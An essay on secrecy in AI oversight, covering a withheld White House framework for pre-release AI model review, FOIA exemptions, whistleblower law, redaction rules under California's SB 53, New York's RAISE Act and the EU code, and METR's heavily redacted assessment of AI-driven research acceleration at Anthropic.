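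The first release was 132 pages from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), reported that the pages revealed almost nothing except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer told Marcus that she expected to agree very soon on a schedule for producing documents. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but the government then declined to produce the key documents.

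The fullest account of that refusal is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and could not release any part of them. It did supply an index describing each record, as Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had asked. American courts have required such indexes since 1973.

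Outsiders learned a little about the secret framework from the index. It is seven pages long and dated July 31. Officials wrote to AI developers at least 28 times between June 25 and September 17 to identify trusted partners, who are drawn from confidential customer lists. A company that has never bought anything from a leading developer can now guess that it had little chance of early access. That is more than it knew in August, but not enough to argue that officials treated it unfairly.

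Voters went to the polls four days after the refusal without having read the framework. Nothing public suggests that officials chose the date with the election in mind, and it may have been the date on the production schedule. Protect Democracy had based its case for urgency mainly on the pace of new models and a vote in Congress on the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and had not listed the midterms as a reason. Voters knew a hidden framework existed, so anyone who objected to the secrecy could vote against the president's party, but they could not hold the party responsible for rules they had not seen.

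### The government's legal grounds

The government relied on four exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act and withheld the framework under three of them. The first was the exemption for national security, which it invoked because disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August a White House official had said that the framework was unclassified. He may have been wrong or have meant only most of it, or somebody may have classified it later. Obama's 2009 order on classification lets officials classify a record even after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision. Protect Democracy had told the court that it was not seeking classified information, so it would find it hard to obtain the framework if a judge accepted this exemption.

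The second exemption covers records that another statute protects. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which keeps confidential the threat information that companies give to officials. Rules for reviewing models do not obviously count as threat information. The third exemption protects advice given before a decision, lawyers' advice and the president's communications. Protect Democracy has a good reply to this exemption for the framework, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies may not use the protection for advice to hide policies they have adopted. In 2013 a federal judge also ordered the Obama administration to release a presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely inside the government.

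The government also used the third exemption for a draft executive order dated May 24, which it identified as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The claim is more persuasive here because the document is a draft containing discussions with government lawyers. But officials finished the framework two months after the draft's date. If they have no later explanation of their authority, anyone who wanted to challenge them would want to know that.

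The government also applied an exemption for confidential commercial information to the letters about trusted partners. A list of customers is an ordinary business secret, and publishing it could help a rival or show an attacker where to find an unreleased model. These are good reasons to hide the names, but they don't explain why the government cannot disclose the criteria for choosing the partners.

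The main dispute over the framework will probably be about national security. The judge may read all seven pages in private, but American judges have rarely overruled the executive on classification. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions when it reported the refusal on November 6, and none has become public since.

Winning the case would give Protect Democracy information, but it would not reverse a decision about any model or partner. A company that read the framework and thought officials had misapplied it would have to bring its own case and persuade the court that judges may review what officials do under a voluntary scheme.

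### Judging secrecy afterwards

According to an old argument, officials may act first in an emergency as long as the public can judge them later. John Locke allowed rulers to act without the law, and sometimes against it, for the public good, and left the people to decide whether they had abused that power. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1810 that an officer who breaks the law to save his country must "throw himself on the justice of his country". The legal scholar Oren Gross revived the idea in 2003, proposing that officials could break the rules in extreme cases if they then openly admitted it and let the public approve or punish what they had done. Applied to secrecy, the argument is that citizens let officials hide something for a time but keep the right to assess it afterwards, so they can still challenge a decision, though late.

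Rahul Sagar doubts that citizens can make much use of this right, because the people they would be judging control the evidence. Jefferson's officer confesses and asks for mercy, but an official who has kept a secret can go on keeping it, and the public may never find out that there was anything to judge. Citizens can therefore exercise a right to assess emergency secrecy only if someone other than the executive decides when the emergency is over and what to release.

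Obtaining records also takes a long time. Under the 2009 order, most classified records of historical value become public automatically only after 25 years, and officials can exempt some for longer. Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond to freedom-of-information requests, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days over a simple request. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reports that it had 144 backlogged requests in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. It received 13 new requests that quarter and processed 110, so it was catching up.

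New frontier models, by contrast, come out every few weeks or months, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. If the government reviewed one a month, it would review 300 before the file on the first became public under the 25-year rule. It would complete two or three reviews in the 84 days that Protect Democracy waited for its refusal. If a developer proved after a year that officials had wrongly held back its model, it could then sell the model, but there would probably be no demand left for it.

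Late review is more useful for rules than for decisions about a single model. Protect Democracy's argument that information about the framework could become outdated within weeks applies more to a list of partners than to the rules for choosing them. The same seven-page framework may govern dozens of models. If a judge ordered its release in 2027, every company whose model came up for review after that could benefit, unless officials had replaced it with a new secret framework by then.

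### Sagar on leaks

Sagar has doubts about courts, legislators and later disclosure, so he concludes that democracies in practice rely on leaks to discover abuses of secrecy. A leaker doesn't need permission and can act while the public still has time to object. The testing programme fits this account, since most of what the public knows about the framework's contents came from leaks to Axios.

Sagar finds this conclusion troubling. An unelected leaker overrules elected officials on what the public should know, and voters cannot remove him for a bad decision. He may want to help a party, a company or his own career. He may also be wrong, because he has seen one file without knowing what is in the others. In September 2002 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Senior members of the Bush administration discussed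 the report on television the same day as evidence of the danger, but the tubes turned out to be for rockets.

An anonymous leak is also hard to contest. When the NSA denied the December report that it was slowing the release of AI models, readers had no document to show them who was right. Leaking the document itself gives the public more to check but may reveal something dangerous along with the abuse. Someone who leaked the classified benchmark to prove that officials had rigged it would also give developers the test questions.

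In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar argues that a leaker should have strong evidence of a real abuse of power, reveal no more than necessary, avoid disproportionate harm to public safety, and normally give his name so that others can examine his motives. These conditions are sensible, but giving a name is a lot to expect of someone who may go to prison. How many leakers do so will depend partly on how well the law protects them.

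### What protects a whistleblower

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some employees of AI developers since January 2026. A developer may not punish employees responsible for dealing with the most serious safety risks for reporting a reasonable belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The act covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper. It also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and as a state law it cannot permit anyone to reveal federal secrets. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill to protect AI workers who report security flaws or violations of the law.

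The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 can protect federal employees who tell even a reporter about unlawful conduct or a serious danger to the public, but not if the information is classified or another statute forbids its release. An employee with classified evidence has to take it to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general. The act does not cover the NSA. Separate rules forbid the intelligence agencies from punishing employees or contractors who report wrongdoing through approved channels, including to the intelligence committees of Congress, but they generally cannot go to court if their agency punishes them anyway.

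None of these laws protects someone who gives classified material to the public. American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence under the Espionage Act, the main law used against leakers. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, a contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending a news site one classified NSA report about Russian attempts to interfere in an election.

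The government's claim that the framework is classified matters to possible leakers as well as to Protect Democracy. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on long flights. His agency's regulations forbade the disclosure, but the court held that a regulation alone did not remove his whistleblower protection. In August, a Treasury employee who believed the framework broke the law might have been able to leak it and rely on that ruling. If the framework is classified, that employee could go to prison for leaking it.

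### What would settle whether challenges can work

The judge in Protect Democracy's case could read the framework and establish when officials classified it, who made the decision and why no sentence of it is safe to release. An order to release some of the text, early enough for companies to use it in the next round of reviews, would show that an outsider can force the government to disclose a rule it wanted to hide. If the judge accepts the refusal without reading the framework, or rules after officials have adopted another one, Sagar's pessimism will look well founded.

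A harder case will arise when a developer contests a classified test result, and a British procedure might help. Since the late 1990s, British courts have used special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who read secret evidence and argue against it for someone who may not see it. They usually cannot discuss the evidence with that person afterwards, which makes it hard to find an innocent explanation that only that person could supply. In 2009 Britain's highest court therefore ruled that people under anti-terrorist control orders must be told enough of the case against them to give their advocates useful instructions. An AI developer could similarly be told that its model failed because the model found flaws in a certain kind of software, without being shown the flaws or the test.

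Nobody knows whether such a procedure could be fast enough for frontier models. To find out, a government would have to give developers and rejected partners a right to a hearing, set a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and publish how long each case took and who won. If challengers sometimes won while their models were still worth selling, that would show they could contest decisions even though the evidence stayed hidden. If the government won every time, outsiders would need an independent reviewer to reexamine some cases and check whether the officials had been right or the advocates had known too little to win.

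## When companies, not governments, withhold the evidence

A developer contesting a classified test needs evidence from a government, but citizens who want to know about AI risk more often need it from developers, who run most of the tests and decide how much to publish. Thompson, Pozen, Sagar and Mokrosinska wrote mainly about officials, whom voters can remove at least indirectly. Voters did not choose the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI and cannot dismiss them, so theories of democratic secrecy may not apply to what those companies withhold.

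### Whether a company owes voters an explanation

Mokrosinska's contrast between secrecy and privacy suggests that a company does not owe citizens the evidence it withholds, because it acts for its owners rather than for citizens. On this view, a company must tell its owners the truth about the business and obey the law, but it may otherwise keep its research private.

The economist Milton Friedman defended this position on democratic grounds in a 1970 essay on the social responsibility of business. He argued that an executive who spends shareholders' money on public goals is in effect taxing them and choosing how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either. One could say the same of an executive who decides what the public ought to know about AI risk. If voters want the evidence, their representatives can pass a law requiring companies to disclose it. But legislators need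 some idea of what evidence exists before they can demand it, and the companies that have it also lobby them about what the law should require.

The opposite position owes much to the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that a transaction stops being private when it seriously affects people who took no part in it, because those people then share an interest in controlling it. American law has long contained a similar idea. In 1877 the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of privately owned grain warehouses because their owners had put them to a use that affected the whole community. Lazar's demand for explanation also covers companies that govern people through computer systems.

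An AI company that sets the acceptable level of risk for everyone is doing something that legislatures normally do. Imposing risk is not enough by itself to make a company's power public, since carmakers impose risks on pedestrians and few people would say that carmakers govern them. Governments publish the crash standards that cars must meet, whereas AI companies have largely written their own rules about how much danger is acceptable. People also cannot avoid the danger by declining to buy the product, because an attacker can use a model against someone who has never heard of it.

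The warehouse case, however, shows only that Illinois was entitled to regulate the owners. Until it did, they could charge what they liked. Dewey's argument likewise shows more clearly that a legislature may demand evidence from AI companies than that a company does wrong by withholding it before the legislature asks.

The three views therefore need adjusting for companies. Mokrosinska's defence does not cover them, because it depends on a right to rule that companies don't have. People who think citizens are owed the rules in full can ask a company to publish its safety thresholds and the reasons for them. Thompson's view is the easiest to extend, because a legislature can openly decide what companies may hide, just as it can for officials.

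### What three sets of rules let companies hide

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have made such decisions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. Developers may redact whatever is necessary from these documents to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify what they redact, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

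New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have let the attorney general read a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace most of it with wording close to California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

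The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. Companies that sign the code give their full safety reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They publish only summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

| Rules | Grounds for redaction | Who sees the full text | Whether the company must explain the redaction |
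|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years | Yes, as far as the grounds for secrecy allow |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California's | Nobody automatically | Yes, on much the same terms |
| The EU's code of practice | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information | The AI Office, except where national security law forbids it | Not to the public |

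California's act meets much of the test for publicly authorized secrecy. Elected legislators debated and passed it, anyone can read the permitted grounds for withholding information, and a reader who finds a gap in a document should be able to learn roughly why it is there. The executive order on classified testing, which no legislature approved, meets less of that test.

But the developer decides both what it needs to cut and how much it can safely explain. Sagar's objection to Gutmann and Thompson therefore applies again, with a company in the executive's place. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but would first have to suspect that a redaction was improper without knowing what was removed. The act sets no time limit on redactions. Developers must keep the full text for five years, which makes a later review possible, but the act does not require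 one.

Congress required American companies to disclose the hazardous chemicals they kept in 1986, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Companies could withhold a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but they had to justify the claim to the Environmental Protection Agency and name the general class of chemical instead. Any member of the public could ask the agency to review the claim, and doctors could obtain the identity when they needed it to treat a patient. An AI law on this model would let companies keep real trade secrets without letting them alone decide what counts as one.

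The European rules do better on access, because a regulator can compare the summary with the full report, but worse on publicity, because European voters have no right to an explanation of what the company removed. Their democratic authorization is also weaker than it looks. The European Parliament voted for the AI Act, but independent experts drafted the code, including its terms on redaction, and the Commission approved it.

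None of these legislatures represents everyone exposed to the risk. California's legislature can agree to a developer's secrecy on behalf of Californians, but British and Texan voters have no part in that decision.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best-documented case of company secrecy about AI risk falls largely outside these rules. In the second half of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's own research. The answer matters outside the company because AI that helps build better AI could give governments less time to prepare for each new danger.

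METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform, according to METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

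METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

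Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a notice at the top, METR states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

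METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. This private version of Thompson's second-order publicity worked, because readers know that they are missing something important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar notice that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without the two notices, readers could not have told these cases apart.

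But no legislature had approved this arrangement. California's redaction rules apply to documents that developers publish to comply with the act, and METR published this one under an agreement with Anthropic. The public got an explanation because METR insisted on one, and a less determined evaluator might have accepted less.

### What readers can infer from the redacted assessment

A reader can reasonably infer that people who saw far more than the public, and whom Anthropic did not pay, believe the acceleration is real. Anthropic broadly agrees with them, so the redacted pages are unlikely to contain a decisive rebuttal. It is harder to say whether the redacted evidence would strengthen the conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a better case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.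 Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word on how far the acceleration could go.

Readers also cannot tell whether each redaction was necessary. Anthropic benefits from withholding information that would speed up its competitors, and a person who worries about AI advancing too quickly might also want it withheld. The company's commercial interest and the public interest may therefore favour the same redaction. The two interests differ over whether to show the evidence in confidence to someone who does not build AI. The public would benefit, because such a person could judge the risk without helping any developer move faster.

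Anthropic had already given the public a less informative account than it gave METR when it published a risk report in August. As Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The published sentence was consistent with the central estimate but omitted the possibility that the true figure was above two.

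The doubt mattered because a doubling in the pace of progress triggers one of Anthropic's own safety rules. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's staff agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Publishing the threshold satisfied those who want public rules, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was following the rule.

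Anthropic told investors more plainly. Cotra reports that in early November the company wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. American law requires companies to tell prospective shareholders about important risks, so voters could learn of this one by reading a document meant for investors.

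### A parliamentary committee asks for the full text

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. A week later Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused. She wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

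Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial information, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by December 11, citing his committee's duty to judge the risks facing "our country and constituents". White's stated reason does not really address his request, since a committee of MPs would not use the information to train a frontier model. She could have added that committees leak, or that a company that gives its secrets to one legislature will soon get requests from many others.

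An earlier case gives companies some reason to worry about what a committee might do. In 2018 another Commons committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. When an American businessman who had copies visited London, the committee sent an officer of the House to his hotel and made him hand them over. It then published about 250 pages. The public learned a good deal about how Facebook had treated its users' data, but the company had no say in what came out. Byrne's committee can also formally demand papers, though the Commons can do little in practice to punish a foreign company that refuses.

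Congress has stronger powers over an American company, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would at least let elected officials, whom voters can remove, decide who sees the evidence.

### Whether an evaluator can stand in for the public

Anthropic's answer to such demands is to let outside evaluators examine the evidence on the public's behalf. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published while METR was at work, the company wrote, "We want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making." It said it could not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would get deep access and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic added that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

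METR met several of Bovens's conditions. It had plenty of information, could question Anthropic's staff, and could judge the company publicly, and its finding about the threshold was unflattering. But it could not order Anthropic to do anything, and the company chose whom to invite. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next investigation has some reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody pays it. Voters also can't replace an evaluator they think is too lenient.

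METR also does not always review a company's decision to withhold evidence. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's reviewers noted that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence for its February report, including an internal survey and internal research tests. They did not review whether leaving that evidence out of the report was appropriate, so only Anthropic had made that judgment.

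Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment, has argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they publish only verdicts, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators. People outside the companies could suffer from a disaster but have much less to gain from speed, so she expects safety standards written with their help to weigh the risk of disaster against speed differently. Even a perfectly accurate evaluator could not choose that balance for them, because it depends on how much risk they are willing to accept.

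### Ignorance that leaves no black bar

A redaction is a shallow secret, because readers can see the gap and ask about it. Companies can also keep the public ignorant without leaving any sign that something is missing, and a law on redaction does little about this.

A company may avoid producing the evidence. In 2006 a federal judge found that American tobacco companies had long had an understanding not to do certain biological research on smoking in their own laboratories, because the results might have been used against them in court. Similarly, an AI developer that never measures how much its models help with a weapon has no results to withhold. A company may also keep outsiders from producing the evidence. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading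 British safety institute. Companies can also use financial pressure to keep former employees from speaking. Until journalists exposed the practice in 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

Allowing a company to redact a trade secret does not mean that legislators have agreed to these practices. Under Thompson's criterion, legislators would have to vote on them separately, for instance by deciding which tests a developer must run and whether it may choose its own evaluator.

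### Evidence that a company shows only to a government

Sharing evidence with officials but not the public can be little better for voters than hiding it, because they have two parties to question and neither has to answer. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings in December, for example, outsiders could not tell whether the companies or the government had decided what to withhold.

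Under SB 53, large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which is close to the subject METR was investigating. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so Californians know that officials receive them but have no right to read them. From 2027, the office will publish anonymized information about safety incidents every year, which is useful but does not cover the companies' risk assessments.

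Federal law gives companies even more influence over what officials may release, because a company's own secrecy can help justify withholding its information from voters. Until 2019, when a company had been required to submit commercial information, most courts let agencies withhold it only if disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to get. That year, in a case brought by a South Dakota newspaper, the Supreme Court rejected the substantial-harm requirement. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Under a 2016 amendment, agencies must still foresee some harm from release before they withhold it.

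European courts have sometimes overturned this kind of secrecy. Companies that sold the weedkiller glyphosate had given safety studies to the EU's food safety agency, which refused to release parts of them, partly to protect the companies' commercial interests. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the refusals, because under EU law the public interest in disclosure overrides commercial interests when the information concerns emissions into the environment. Europeans can also ask the Commission for documents about AI models, but no equivalent rule automatically puts disclosing evidence of AI risk above a company's commercial interests, so they would have to persuade the Commission or a judge in each case.

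Officials who have seen a company's evidence also become responsible for how they respond to it. Suppose a developer privately warns a minister about a dangerous model and the minister does nothing. If the model later causes harm, the company can say it told the government, and the minister can say the information belonged to the company. Voters could assign blame more fairly if the law required the government to publish a record of when it received evidence of a serious risk, which company provided it, and what kind of danger it concerned. In most cases where even this record would help an attacker, a short delay in publishing it would be enough.

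### When a general permission would be enough

Whether a law like California's authorizes a particular redaction depends partly on what legislators thought they were permitting. When they voted for SB 53 in September 2025, they probably expected developers to hide training methods and security details. It is much less clear that they expected "trade secrets" to cover most of the best evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Pozen's problem of specification applies to companies as much as to spies, since almost any inconvenient finding about a product is commercially sensitive if described generally enough.

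Legislators could settle what they meant by voting again now that they know about METR's assessment. If they openly voted to let companies keep such evidence from the public, and someone reviewed the decision later, Thompson's followers would have little to object to. Letting companies keep it from legislative committees as well would be harder to defend, because legislators would lose their own means of checking whether companies had done only what the vote allowed. People who think citizens are owed the rules and the reasons for them could accept companies withholding data on training, but not a secret threshold.

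It would also help to know how companies use their existing permission to redact. An independent reviewer could read a random sample of the passages that developers have cut and keep on file, and publish how many cuts were necessary on the grounds the law allows. If nearly all were, a general permission would look adequate. If many hid only embarrassing results, or facts that competitors already knew, legislators would have good reason to make companies justify each redaction to someone else before publication. In Britain, Byrne's committee could do something similar with METR's full assessment, if Anthropic lets committee members read it in confidence. They could then tell the public whether the redactions conceal anything that voters needed to know, without revealing what it is.
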